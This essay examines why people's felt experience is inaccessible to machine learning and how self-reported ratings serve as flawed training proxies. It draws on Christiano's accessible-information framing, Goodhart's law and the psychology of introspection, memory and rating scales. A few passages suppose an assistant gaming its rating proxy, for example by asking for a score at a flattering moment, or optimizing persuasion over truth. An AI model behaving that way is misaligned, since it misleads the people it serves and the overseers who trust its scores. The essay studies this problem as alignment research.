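# What People Experience and What They Report: An Inaccessible Target for Machine Learning

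## What people feel, what they say, and what a machine can be trained on

Machine learning builds software by adjusting it until it fits recorded data, but feelings leave no direct record. A developer who wants a system to make people feel better therefore trains it on a substitute, usually people's reports of how they feel, such as ratings, survey answers, or a thumbs up or down. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people actually want, treat the difference between what people feel and what they say as a small, clear case of a wider problem.

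Suppose a developer builds Alice an assistant whose one job is to make her days better. It can rearrange her calendar, pick music, suggest a walk or remind her to phone her sister. Each night it asks her to rate the day from 0 to 10, and the number she types is the assistant's score.

Here, *experience* means what a person feels at a given time, such as a headache or the pleasure of a good lunch. A *report* is anything a person says, writes or selects to describe an experience. Alice's nightly number is a retrospective report, because she gives it from memory. A number typed during lunch would be a moment report.

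Some existing systems are rather like Alice's. In *Offline Contextual Multi-armed Bandits for Mobile Health Interventions*, Ameko, Boukhechba and colleagues (2020) used phone data from 114 people with high social anxiety to build a system that recommends strategies for handling difficult emotions. It is a contextual bandit, a method that learns from a context (at home, in the evening, with a certain level of social anxiety), an action (one of ten strategies, such as tackling the problem head on) and a reward. The reward was based on how effective participants thought a strategy had been. *Using Adaptive Bandit Experiments to Increase and Investigate Engagement in Mental Health* (2023) describes an eight-week programme of messages about self-compassion, in which people rate the helpfulness of each sequence of messages from 1 to 5. The algorithm uses those ratings, and clicks on the links,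 to choose what to send next.

### How a score gets into a model

A model is a large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn an input into an output. In the simplest kind of training, the developer has inputs paired with the right answers, called labels. Suppose the input is everything the assistant logged about Alice's Tuesday, the label is her rating of 8, and the model outputs 6. A formula called the loss turns this error into a penalty (with squared error, (8 − 6)² = 4), and the training procedure adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. After enough nights, the model may predict Alice's ratings quite well.

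To improve someone's day rather than only predict how they will rate it, the developer trains the assistant on rewards. The assistant tries something and receives a number, and the training procedure makes whatever preceded high numbers more likely. One number a night is very little to learn from, so developers often train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict the ratings a person would give. They then use its output to score thousands of plans that nobody has lived through. The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a study led from Google DeepMind, calls it a key component in shaping how conversational agents behave.

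Ameko and colleagues did something similar on a small scale. They fitted a simple statistical model, r̂(x, a), which predicts the reward of strategy a in context x, and from such predictions worked out which strategy to recommend. Their participants had chosen their own strategies, so for most combinations of person, moment and strategy there was no rating at all, and a prediction had to fill the hole. One of their methods corrects the predictions where a real reward r exists:

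r̂(x, a) + w · (r − r̂(x, a))

The weight w is larger when the person was unlikely to have picked that strategy, which makes up for its rarity in the data. The method deals carefully with errors in *predicting* ratings, but it can't correct errors in the ratings themselves, because r and r̂ both come from those ratings. The test of success also relied on the ratings. The recommender did significantly better than random choice and better than what participants had done on their own, measured by average reward, which Ameko and colleagues call usefulness. The test used logged data, so nobody had yet followed the recommender's advice.

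Now suppose Alice felt wretched on Monday and fine on Tuesday but typed 7 both nights, and the logs for the two days happen to match. Training makes the same adjustment for both days because the calculation has no input that reflects the difference in how she felt.

### Writing the goal down, or labelling examples

A developer can specify a learning system's goal in two ways. One is to write it as a formula or a program, which works for chess because the rules determine who has won. The other is to collect examples and label them. This works for recognizing cats, because almost anyone can say whether a photograph has a cat in it, even though nobody can write down what a cat looks like pixel by pixel.

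The first way doesn't yet work for experience because there is no agreed theory to base a formula on. A formula for how Alice's Tuesday felt would have to derive the feeling from things a computer can register, like her heart rate or the words in her messages. Gabriel and colleagues say that no tool exists for measuring pleasure, and that researchers therefore use measurable stand-ins, including people's own reports of it.

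So the developer falls back on labels. Labelling works for cats because the labeller can see the cat. Only Alice knows how her Tuesday felt, so the labeller has to rely on her report. Researchers who study emotion regularly face this problem. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of people who use role-play AI companions, notes that text gives only weak signs of emotional states and that emotion-classification software is still limited in tracking them in detail over time. The study measured emotion entirely through self-report, using questionnaires on depression, loneliness and social anxiety, and frequent mood reports by emoji.

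*MindPilot* (2026) is a more surprising case because it relied on ratings even though brain recordings were available. The system chooses images to steer a viewer's brain activity, guided by EEG, which records electrical signals from the scalp. But when the aim was to improve how people felt, the researchers replaced the EEG feedback with participants' ratings of each image from 0 (sad, unpleasant) to 1 (happy, pleasant). Over ten steps, the average rating for ten participants rose from 0.45 to 0.60. We can't tell from the ratings alone how much the participants' feelings changed, and it is harder to say whether a brain or body measurement could show this.

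### Accessible and inaccessible information

In 2020, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the problem in general form. He divides facts into accessible and inaccessible ones, and a fact can become accessible in two ways.

Christiano describes two ways that information can be accessible to a machine learning system. The first is direct checking. If a model predicts what Alice will say tomorrow, the trainer can wait until tomorrow and compare. The second is transfer. The simplest model that gets the checkable facts right may also output other facts, and those count as accessible too. A summary in the Alignment Newsletter gives the example of a system that learns to predict what happens in a day and turns out to predict what happens in a month. Christiano defines accessible information as the smallest set of facts closed under these two steps, so it includes facts that someone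 can check with the help of other accessible facts. All other information is inaccessible. He offers this as an informal definition, admits that checking comes in degrees, and says he is unsure how far transfer can be trusted.

Each of his examples pairs a fact that is accessible to a trainer with one that is inaccessible or harder to check. He pairs what Alice will say with what she is thinking, whether someone is coughing with what their immune system is doing, a company's market price with the true worth of its intellectual property, and whether an argument convinces people with whether it is correct. In each pair, the second fact helps cause or explain the first, or at least ought to, so a good predictor of the first might well contain information about the second.

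That last point gives some hope that a model will learn about feelings by transfer, since the best way to predict Alice's number may be to build a detailed internal picture of her mood. Christiano finds this kind of thing plausible, but he doubts that the picture would come out in readable form, because turning it into a description takes extra machinery that the prediction task doesn't require. Facts that a model has inferred and uses without stating them are its *latent knowledge*. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* gives a similar example from astronomy, in which a civilisation has machine learning but has never had a Newton. It trains a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions and gets accurate forecasts many days ahead, but it still doesn't know the laws of mechanics.

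Training the model to answer questions about Alice's mood doesn't obviously help either, since the result may be a *direct translator*, which puts the model's own best estimate into words, or a *human simulator*, which predicts the answer a person would give or approve. A later explainer, *Introduction to inaccessible information*, uses the example that Alice refused ice cream because she was depressed. Anyone at the table can confirm that she refused, but nobody can directly check whether depression was the reason. That remains inaccessible unless someone can build a second, already trusted model to check the first.

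### Alice knows how she feels

There is an obvious puzzle here. Somebody *can* check how Alice feels, namely Alice. Why call the fact inaccessible?

Even if Alice knows her own feelings perfectly, they are inaccessible as a training target. Accessibility depends on what the trainer can check and, ultimately, on what the loss formula can take as an input. The formula takes a number, which Alice has to choose, and her choice can depend on things besides the feeling, such as wanting to go to bed or wanting the assistant to stop suggesting walks. This is true even if Alice is also the developer, because her training run would still use the number she entered rather than the feeling itself.

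The report still has some value. If Alice answers honestly and her numbers follow her feelings closely, a system that learns from the numbers will probably do her some good. A lot depends on how closely the numbers follow her feelings, especially once a capable system is working to push the numbers up.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the one that matters. Psychologists say that a proxy has high construct validity when it relates closely to the thing it stands for. Gabriel and colleagues point out that validity often trades off against ease of measurement. Income, for example, is easy to measure but often fails to turn into satisfaction with life. They also mention a study of people near the end of life in which current illness, a seemingly sensible proxy for well-being, accounted for only 20% of the variation in reported well-being,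 which is itself a proxy.

Christiano had already written about proxies the year before his definition. Posting as paulfchristiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, he set goals that are easy to measure beside the harder goals people have in mind:

- persuading someone, against helping them work out what is true
- making someone feel less uncertain, against giving them more knowledge
- raising the life satisfaction a person reports, against helping that person live a good life
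- getting the number of reported crimes down, against preventing crime
- increasing wealth on paper, against increasing real control over resources

Institutions already favor the goal that is easier to measure in each pair. Christiano argues that machine learning will widen the gap, because a system can search a huge number of strategies for whatever moves the measured quantity, and this kind of trial and error works only where there is something to measure. He expects that people will notice the failures and patch the proxies for a while, but that the patching will eventually become too complicated for unaided human reasoning. He supports these forecasts with an argument but no data.

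This tendency is usually called *Goodhart's law*, though the slogan that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target is too strong. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines when maximising a proxy does harm, using a simple example. There are two good things, happiness (x) and beauty (y), and the true value of a situation is x + y. Resources are limited, so 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. The best possible mix has about 3.32 of each, for a total value of about 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so someone maximises x alone and ends up with x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. This is a clear loss if the world began with 3 of each, a total of 6, but a slight gain if it began with 2 of each, a total of 4.

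Whether the law leads to harm therefore depends on how good things were at the start and how far the neglected part can fall. In the second world, the harm is prevented because beauty cannot fall below zero.

Alice's rating is a different sort of proxy from happiness in the example, which was one part of what mattered. The 8 she types is not part of her experience of her day, and the developer uses it only because it tends to rise and fall with the feeling. Neth calls this a correlated proxy and argues that the result behind the example, that resources drain away from whatever the proxy leaves out, extends to it with some relaxed assumptions. If Alice's assistant can raise the number by making her day pleasant or, with less effort, by asking at a flattering moment, the score does not reward the first over the second.

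### Experience, satisfaction and what is good for Alice

Christiano listed reported life satisfaction as the easy goal and a good life as the hard one. How a person feels from hour to hour is different from both, but people often confuse the three.

Plant (2023), in *Can I Get A Little Less Life Satisfaction, Please?*, distinguishes feeling happy from being satisfied with life. The standard survey question asks people to judge how satisfied they are with their lives overall nowadays, from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"), and this judgement can differ from how they feel. Plant borrows two examples from the philosopher Daniel Haybron. Gloomy philosophers may be satisfied with their lives because they think their work is worthwhile, while people in a small town may have pleasant days but be dissatisfied because they long for a faster life. The *World Happiness Report* ranks countries by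 life satisfaction, so Plant thinks it has the wrong name. Being satisfied with your life can feel good, but he argues that for someone who cares about feelings, counting only that feeling is like counting only how happy people are on Tuesdays.

The third thing is *welfare*, or well-being, meaning what is ultimately good for a person. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three groups, which differ greatly in how much weight they give to experience.

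Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain, so it depends only on experience. Desire theorists hold that welfare is getting what one wants. On their view, a pleasant afternoon adds to Alice's welfare if she wanted one, and a fulfilled wish can add to it even if she feels nothing. Plant classes the view that welfare consists entirely in life satisfaction as a desire theory, in which the desire is about one's life as a whole. Objective-list theorists hold that several things, such as knowledge, friendship and usually pleasure, are good for Alice whatever her attitude to them. On their view, a system that made her feel wonderful but left her ignorant and friendless would have done badly.

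You don't have to be a hedonist to care about experience, though. Pain seems bad for the person in it on nearly any view, and most people who help a friend through a bad week want the friend to feel better, not merely to say so. Plant, who leans towards hedonism, points to infants and many animals. They can't judge their lives as a whole, so if welfare were life satisfaction, nothing could go better or worse for them. That is very hard to believe of a baby with an earache, who can't fill in a rating scale either.

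Suppose Alice spends a Thursday at an old friend's funeral. She felt terrible for most of it, she is glad she went, and going was probably good for her. At eleven the assistant asks how the day was, which could refer to any of the three. She could type 2 for the feeling or 8 for the judgement, and the log will show only the number, not which she meant.

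## Errors in noticing and remembering an experience

Before Alice can type a number at eleven at night, she has to have noticed how she felt during the day and still remember it. She can make an honest mistake at either step, before she starts choosing a number.

Psychologists know more about errors in remembering an experience than about errors in noticing it, because they can compare what people say at the time with what they say afterwards. Noticing has no earlier report to compare against, so much of the evidence for errors in it comes from examples that readers can try on themselves.

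### Can people be wrong about what they feel right now?

In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that most people are poor at introspection, which means attending to your own experience and judging what it is like. He thinks people make large mistakes about experiences they are having at that moment, even when they are calm and trying hard. Descartes, by contrast, thought he could doubt nearly everything except his own current experience. On this view, you might be dreaming the tomato in front of you, but you can't be wrong that you seem to see red. Schwitzgebel still doesn't want to give up introspection, because he thinks a science of the mind needs it.

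In one of his examples, his wife remarks that he seems angry about being stuck with the dishes again. He looks honestly for any anger, finds none and tells her so. He then concludes that she was right, as she usually is, because she reads his face better than he reads his own mind. If she was right, his moment report was sincere but false.

One objection is that he may have been angry without feeling it, so "I don't feel angry" was accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *Can People Be Honestly Wrong About Their Own Experiences?* defends this view with the example of someone who says they aren't hungry and then wolfs down a meal. Their body needed food, but they didn't consciously feel hungry, so they described their experience correctly. The post admits that this defense is close to a tautology, since any evidence against a report can be attributed to something other than the experience.

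The post's conclusion is less confident, partly because of a story from Sam Harris about a woman who told a Tibetan Buddhist master that she had had no thoughts for over a week. He asked her to sit quietly and tell him when the next thought came. Within about a minute, she was no longer certain. If she had been lying, she could have kept up the claim, so it seems she had been thinking all along without noticing.

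Schwitzgebel believes that he felt his anger over the dishes, and that he would have found it if he had known how to look. I can't see how this example could settle whether he felt it, because a face can show anger without showing whether the person feels it.

His other main example is more convincing. The eye picks up fine detail only in a central area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length, but when asked how much of their desk they see sharply at any one moment, most people say a fairly wide patch, perhaps a square foot. In a test suggested by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a person draws a playing card without looking at it, holds it out to one side, and slowly brings it towards the middle while looking straight ahead. Most people are astonished at how close to the middle the card has to come before they can tell a jack from a queen.

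The card shows that people overestimate what they can *detect*, but they could still be right about their experience, because memory and background knowledge might fill in the rest of the scene so that it really does seem sharp. Schwitzgebel therefore asks people to fix their gaze on one point and notice how things seem away from it. Most of those he has talked to decide, to their surprise, that the clarity drops off within a few degrees and that their original answer was wrong. He suspects that they had looked straight at the stapler, then at the pen, and concluded that both were clear at once.

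The argument works even if the new answer is wrong. If visual experience really is sharp all over, then these careful people were right at first and later talked themselves into a big mistake. If reflecting on an experience changes it, both answers could have been true when people gave them, but people would then have missed the change, which also counts against the reliability of introspection.

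The evidence is informal, though, and comes mostly from conversations with a philosopher who has his own view on the question and says he hopes he hasn't browbeaten anyone. He gives one head count, from a 2002 summer seminar for philosophers of mind. After a week on related questions, 17 of them held that thinking has a feel of its own, beyond mental images and inner speech, and eight disagreed. Unless their minds differ enormously, at least eight of these philosophers were wrong about an experience they have all day.

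### Strong and simple feelings

In *Self-Ignorance*, Schwitzgebel agrees that if someone drops a 60-pound barbell on your toe, you are very unlikely to be wrong about being in pain. He also grants that people probably know the gist of their emotions and their sleepiness when they stop to think about them. He objects only that optimists about introspection treat cases like crushed toes and seeing bright red objects as typical. Mild pains are easy to confuse with itches, and patients can struggle to tell a dentist which tooth hurts.

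This is a large concession for Alice's assistant, which only has to estimate whether she felt good or bad, and roughly how much. It doesn't have to determine whether her sadness has a location, or whether she thinks in words or pictures. Unfortunately, most afternoons involve only faint feelings, such as mild boredom or irritation that can last for hours. I think a moment report will usually be less dependable for these than for a migraine or a burst of delight, where it will usually be dependable.

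Schwitzgebel also has a guess about why people are so confident. Someone who misjudges the width of a doorway finds out when they bang their shoulder, but nothing shows them that they misjudged their mood at four o'clock. Without correction, he suggests, people come to enjoy being the only expert on their own experience.

### Asking at random moments

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt tries to get better reports by having people record their experiences right after they happen. He gives people a beeper that goes off at random times during their day. At each beep, they jot down whatever they were experiencing just before it. Within a day or so, an interviewer goes through the notes with them in detail, trying to separate what they experienced from what they assume they must have experienced. After enough beeps, Hurlburt can compare these reports with the person's general beliefs about themselves.

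What people believe about their experience in general often doesn't match what they report when a beeper prompts them to sample it. Schwitzgebel, who finds this sampling work convincing, describes a man who was often having angry thoughts about his children when the beeper went off, but who sincerely denied having such thoughts in general. Other people expect their samples to be full of abstract ideas, or of sex, and find almost none of either. People are also poor judges of how much of their mental life is inner speech or pictures.

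A person can report many separate moments and still be wrong about the overall pattern. If Alice says "I'm generally fine with my job", the assistant learns less from that than from twenty answers to "what was going on just now?" This assumes that reports prompted by a beeper are more accurate than general ones. That seems likely, since they rely less on memory and require no generalising, but Schwitzgebel warns that untrained people's reports of fine detail are unstable, and that trained people's reports may agree because they have absorbed a theory.

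### Knowing what you feel and knowing why

People who distrust introspection often cite a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, *Telling More Than We Can Know*. Its findings mostly concern how well people identify the causes of their judgments and behavior, rather than how accurately they notice or remember their experiences.

*Awareness of Unawareness* (Kozuch and Nichols, 2011) describes two of the experiments. In one, people took a placebo pill and then accepted electric shocks of rising strength. The experimenters told some of them that the pill would cause palpitations, irregular breathing and butterflies in the stomach, which are in fact effects of the shocks. This group took on average four times as much shock as people told to expect numb feet and itching, presumably because they blamed their symptoms on the pill. When an interviewer asked why they had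 taken so much, only three of 12 mentioned anything like this. A typical subject answered that he had built radios as a boy and had perhaps got used to shocks.

In the other experiment, people memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a laundry detergent. Nearly all the participants could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave a pair as the reason for their answer.

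People in both cases could have been right about how they felt. The man with the radios could have known exactly how frightened he was and how much the shocks hurt, but he was wrong about why he had put up with them. Kozuch and Nichols distinguish mental *states*, such as feeling happy, from mental *processes*, such as becoming angry because of something one has thought about. They point out that Nisbett and Wilson deny that people have access to their mental processes but accept that they have at least some access to their mental states.

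Nisbett and Wilson's findings matter for machine learning because developers often ask about causes without meaning to. The social-anxiety recommender and the self-compassion programme both learned from answers to some version of "Did it help?" To answer that, people have to compare how they feel with how they would have felt otherwise, and Nisbett and Wilson's participants were bad at that kind of question. "How do you feel?" is a safer question, and the developer can then work out what helped by comparing people who got different messages.

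### The cold-water experiment

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 male students put a hand in painfully cold water in two trials. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14 °C for 60 seconds. The long trial used the other hand and began the same way, but the student then kept his hand in for another 30 seconds while the experimenters quietly warmed the water to about 15 °C. Some students did the short trial first and others the long one.

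Throughout, the students turned a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. At 60 seconds the average ratings were almost identical, 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one. Over the extra 30 seconds of the long trial, the rating fell by an average of 2.65 but stayed well above zero. The long trial therefore included all the discomfort of the short one, plus 30 seconds of milder pain.

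The students then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the long one. Of the 21 whose discomfort had dropped by at least two points, 17 chose the long one. The other 11 students, who had felt little or no relief, split almost evenly.

The sample is small, and if people had chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in twenty. Kahneman and colleagues worried that using the dial might have drawn attention to the worst and last moments, so they repeated the experiment without it, and 24 of 37 people chose the long trial. That result is weaker on its own, but across the two experiments 46 of 69 people chose the long trial, and coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven less than one time in a hundred.

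On average, the students judged correctly which trial was longer, yet they said that the longer one had caused less discomfort overall. Kahneman and colleagues distinguish recalling an episode from evaluating it, and they think the mistake lies mostly in the evaluation, not in the recall. The students had the information about duration but didn't use it. One of them, after comparing the lengths, muttered that his choice didn't seem to make much sense.

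### The peak-end rule and duration neglect

Psychologists explain the result with the *peak-end rule*, under which people's overall rating of a past episode depends mainly on how they felt at its most intense moment and at its end. A related finding, *duration neglect*, is that the episode's length makes little difference to the rating.

Both conflict with what Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) call temporal monotonicity, the principle that adding moments of misery to an experience should make it worse overall. The simplest measure that satisfies this principle is a sum. If you have nine painful injections rather than seven, you suffer the pain of seven plus the pain of two more. But when Fredrickson and Kahneman showed people short and long versions of film clips, the length hardly affected the ratings people gave afterwards.

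A longer, worse episode can get the better rating. For example, a patient might report pain every five minutes, from 0 (none) to 10, giving 2, 5 and 8 in one procedure and 2, 5, 8 and 4 in another.

| | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the reports | 15 | 19 |
| Average of peak and end | (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 | (8 + 4) / 2 = 6 |
| Average of all the reports | 5 | 4.75 |

The second procedure has more total pain, but the peak-end rule predicts that the patient will remember it as less bad. In an earlier study, Varey and Kahneman presented the same numbers to people as another person's discomfort during an unpleasant experience. People judged the longer series to be much less unpleasant. They had never felt the pain, so they could not have forgotten it, which again suggests that the error occurs in evaluating the experience.

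The plain average in the bottom row also improves when someone adds a stretch that is milder than the average so far. A person who averaged every moment perfectly would therefore still slightly prefer the longer procedure.

### The colonoscopy studies

Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman studied 154 people having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a flexible camera through the bowel, and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. The colonoscopy patients reported their pain every minute and judged the whole procedure afterwards. Their later judgements tracked the pain at its worst moment and in the final minutes. Kahneman and colleagues add that the colonoscopies lasted from four to 69 minutes, and that duration had no significant effect on how patients rated them. The doctors and nurses, who hadn't seen the patients' ratings, also ignored duration when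 they estimated each patient's discomfort.

Nobody had changed the endings in that study, so Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman ran a randomised trial with 682 patients (*Memories of colonoscopy*, 2003). Half had the usual procedure. For the other half, the doctor finished by letting the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes, which hurts less than the rest of the examination. The patients didn't know which group they were in.

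The worst pain was around 8 out of 10 in both groups. Pain in the final three minutes averaged 1.7 with the gentler ending and 2.5 without it. When patients later rated their total discomfort on a ten-point line, the averages were 4.4 and 4.9, respectively. This half-point difference is small but very unlikely to be due to chance.

This trial shows that a better ending makes for a better memory. It does not prove that patients prefer more pain, though people often describe it that way, because the two groups reported about the same total pain. The longer version took less than a minute more on average, and its average pain was slightly lower. Multiplying average pain by average length gives about 97 for the longer version and 99 for the usual one. The cold-water experiment is stronger evidence that people will choose the option with more pain, because the same person went through both versions.

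Redelmeier and his co-authors also hoped that patients with better memories of the procedure would be more willing to return for another. Over about five years, 53% returned, compared with 48% of the group given the usual procedure, a difference that chance could easily produce. The difference became statistically significant only after they adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and what the doctors had found.

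In the same trial, patients' later ratings were more closely related to their average pain than to their worst or final pain alone, which counts somewhat against the peak-end rule. A correlation is 0 when two measures have no linear relation and 1 when they move together perfectly. The later ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with average pain, 0.44 with worst pain and 0.33 with final pain. Their correlation with the length of the procedure was only 0.10, which supports duration neglect.

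### What later studies found

Later research has largely supported that pattern. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis of 174 results, found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and retrospective ratings. This is large for psychology, though it leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained. Duration had essentially no effect. But the average over the whole experience predicted the ratings about as well as the peak and end did.

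It is hard to tell whether people remember an episode by its average feeling or by its peak and end, because an episode with a terrible peak and a bad ending usually has a bad average too. Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019), in *From Experience to Memory*, tried to separate the two with a virtual-reality film of about 14 minutes that had both pleasant and frightening scenes. Among 40 students, the average feeling over the whole film predicted the remembered experience better than the peak and end did. However, the students rated the scenes only after the film had finished and they had retold the story, so the ratings meant to capture each moment were also memories, which may have favored the average.

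Other researchers have found the peak-end bias, or something close to it, outside the original settings. In *All's Bad That Ends Bad*, Müller, Witteman and colleagues (2019) report the bias for fear. They showed 64 women a horror clip that either stopped at the most frightening moment or continued to a milder ending. In *Which Moments Matter?* (2026), public transport passengers rated their journeys as they travelled and again afterwards. A combination of the lowest moment and the end best predicted their ratings of the whole trip.

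*End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes research in which the peak and end of an event predicted people's ratings soon afterward but stopped doing so somewhere between three and seven weeks later. By then, people seemed to rely more on what they knew about the event in general than on its details.

The same review reports that when people in three national samples judged a whole day, the best predictor of their judgment was the average of their feelings, with each part of the day weighted by how long it lasted. They largely ignored the ending. These studies asked people to reconstruct the day from memory, so both the feelings and the overall judgment were retrospective. Still, people may remember a long, mixed day more accurately than a minute of cold water. Alice's days are also all about the same length, so ignoring their total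 duration won't cause much error. It could cause more error in answers to questions like "how was the meeting?" or "how was the walk?", because one episode may last ten times as long as another.

### Comparing one report with another

The students turned a dial and the patients moved a marker on a screen to report what they felt in the moment, and the experimenters compared those reports with later ones. None of these experiments measured pain or pleasure directly, so they show only that the two kinds of report disagree. To conclude that memory is at fault, you also have to assume that the reports made in the moment are closer to the experience.

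That assumption is usually sensible, since someone reporting pain during a colonoscopy doesn't have to remember it or add it up. But a moment report still depends on noticing the experience, with the difficulties Schwitzgebel describes, and on choosing a position on a scale. Using different scales for moment and later reports can also make them harder to compare. *Comparing Continuous and Retrospective Emotion Ratings in Remote VR Study* (2024) found that ratings of pleasantness given during a video differed significantly from ratings given afterwards in three of four conditions, but people used a two-dimensional plane for one set and a nine-point scale for the other. The researchers thought the difference in scales was unlikely to explain the whole gap, since ratings of excitement didn't show the same pattern, but the study doesn't rule it out.

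The cold-water experiment is less exposed to this problem because both trials began with the same 60 seconds at the same temperature, so the argument doesn't rest entirely on the dial. But the argument still assumes that the last 30 seconds were bad. The dial's scale ran only from no discomfort to extreme discomfort, so students couldn't report that the warming water was a pleasant relief. If the relief was pleasant enough to outweigh the remaining pain, the long trial may have been better, in which case the 22 students who chose it made no mistake.

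Kahneman and colleagues would reply that if participants were offered a dry towel after 60 seconds, none would choose to keep their hand in the cold water. I find that persuasive, but they didn't give participants that choice.

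## Turning a feeling into an answer on a scale

Suppose Alice noticed how she felt on Tuesday, remembers it correctly, and concludes that the day was pretty good. She still has to pick a number. She can't tell from the feeling whether "pretty good" is a 7 or an 8, because pleasure has no unit the way length has centimetres.

Economists call a person's way of turning a feeling into an answer their *reporting function*. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales*, this function has to meet two conditions before anyone can take the numbers at face value. It has to be linear, so that going from 3 to 4 reflects the same change in feeling as going from 8 to 9. It also has to be comparable, so that a 7 from Alice means the same as a 7 from Ben, or from Alice a year ago.

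### People use scales differently

If Alice types 8 and Ben types 7, she may feel better than he does, or she may just use higher numbers for the same feeling. To distinguish these possibilities, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, also asked people to rate things that are the same for everyone. In one question, people rated how dark a grey circle was on a slider from 0 to 100. Differences in their answers mostly reflect how they use the slider, though screens and eyesight vary a little.

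The main sample was 3,358 American online workers, who rated nine pictures of this sort and 33 aspects of their own lives. People who gave the pictures higher numbers also tended slightly to give their lives higher numbers, with a correlation of 0.12. The darkness of a circle has nothing to do with how someone's year went, so the likely explanation is differences in how people use the scale. When Benjamin and colleagues adjusted for these differences and for random errors in people's answers, the variance in well-being across people shrank by more than half.

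Some people answer life-satisfaction questions with only a few favourite numbers. Barrington-Leigh (2024) finds that education predicts who does this, and argues that the habit has led researchers to underestimate how much education and income add to satisfaction.

### The form and setting of the question

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) asked British adults how satisfied they were with their lives and told a random subset to treat the steps on the scale as equal. Because the subset was random, the two groups should have been about equally satisfied, so a systematic difference in their answers would come from the instruction.

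They used that difference to work out how unevenly people space the steps when nobody tells them how. On an index from 0 (equal steps) to 1 (as uneven as possible), the result was 0.119 in a sample of 584. This effect is small, and the true effect may be smaller. The index can't go below zero, so chance differences between the groups would push it up even if the instruction did nothing.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as an error. Oparina and Srisuma (2019), in *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification*, list experiments in which people reported different life satisfaction after finding a dime in a copy machine, getting a chocolate bar or watching their football team win. If you want to know how someone's life is going overall, the dime's effect is an error. But the dime may well have made the person feel better for a few minutes, and a report of how they feel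 at that moment should reflect that. For Alice's assistant, it would be an error if a funny message she had just read at eleven at night raised her rating of the whole day.

The order of questions and the labels on the scale also affect answers. Order matters because people try to stay consistent with what they have already said. In *A Well-Being Snapshot in a Changing World*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues collected ratings under four sets of labels and needed a separate method to pool them. One set ran from "the lowest you can imagine" to "the highest you can imagine".

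### Saying what is expected

Alice may also have one number in mind and type another, perhaps because she thinks a 4 sounds ungrateful after a nice walk. Psychologists call this social desirability bias, and it is hard to measure because nobody records the number she decided against.

Oparina and Srisuma tried to detect misreporting statistically in a survey of 35,000 British households. They used measures of each person's mental health and neuroticism, a personality trait that includes a tendency to worry. They assumed that these two measures are linked only through people's true life satisfaction. If reports matched true satisfaction, the measures would be unrelated among people who gave the same answer. They found that the measures were still related among these people, both in the whole sample and in 26 of 32 subgroups. They also estimated that women overstate their satisfaction relative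 to men, which might explain why women report higher satisfaction in most rich countries despite lower incomes.

This is a big assumption, and Oparina and Srisuma acknowledge that they can't test it. Worriers may well score worse on a mental-health questionnaire than calmer people who are just as satisfied, which would produce a leftover link without any misreporting. Their method also doesn't separate social pressure from passing moods and the design of the questionnaire, so the result for women is consistent with people saying what is expected of them but doesn't show that this is the cause.

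### Why ordered answers don't settle who is happier

*The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) argues that there is a problem even if everyone is honest and understands the question in the same way, because many surveys offer only ordered phrases such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". Researchers usually score these 1, 2 and 3 and compare averages. The order of the phrases justifies giving "very happy" the highest score, but it doesn't determine how much higher that score should be.

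Suppose half of group A answers 1 and half answers 3, while all of group B answers 2. Here are three ways to score the answers, all of which keep them in the right order:

| Scores for the three answers | Average of A | Average of B | Happier group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| 1, 2, 5 | 3 | 2 | A |
| 1, 2.8, 3 | 2 | 2.8 | B |

Compared with B, half of A is one lower step down and half is one upper step up. The gap between the averages is therefore

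A − B = ½ × (upper step − lower step)

and its sign depends entirely on which step is bigger. The answers contain no information about that.

Some comparisons don't have this problem. If half of A answered 2 and half answered 3, while B still answered 2, A would rank higher under any scoring that kept the order. In general, the ranking stays the same under any such scoring if one group has at least as many people as the other above every cut-off, and more above at least one.

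Bond and Lang doubt that even this is enough. Bond explained to Purdue University (2019) that each answer is a very broad category, and people within it can differ in how happy they are. The members of A who said "pretty happy" might be barely so, while everyone in B was close to "very happy". B could then have the higher average after all.

Researchers often rank groups by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each one. Bond and Lang show that this settles the ranking of two groups only if both curves have exactly the same spread. Otherwise, stretching one end of the scale can reverse the ranking. They reexamined nine well-known areas of happiness research and found none where the answers settled the ranking without assumptions of this kind. The areas listed in the empirical companion to *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* include comparisons between countries, the effects of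 marriage and children, and the claim that happiness dips in middle age.

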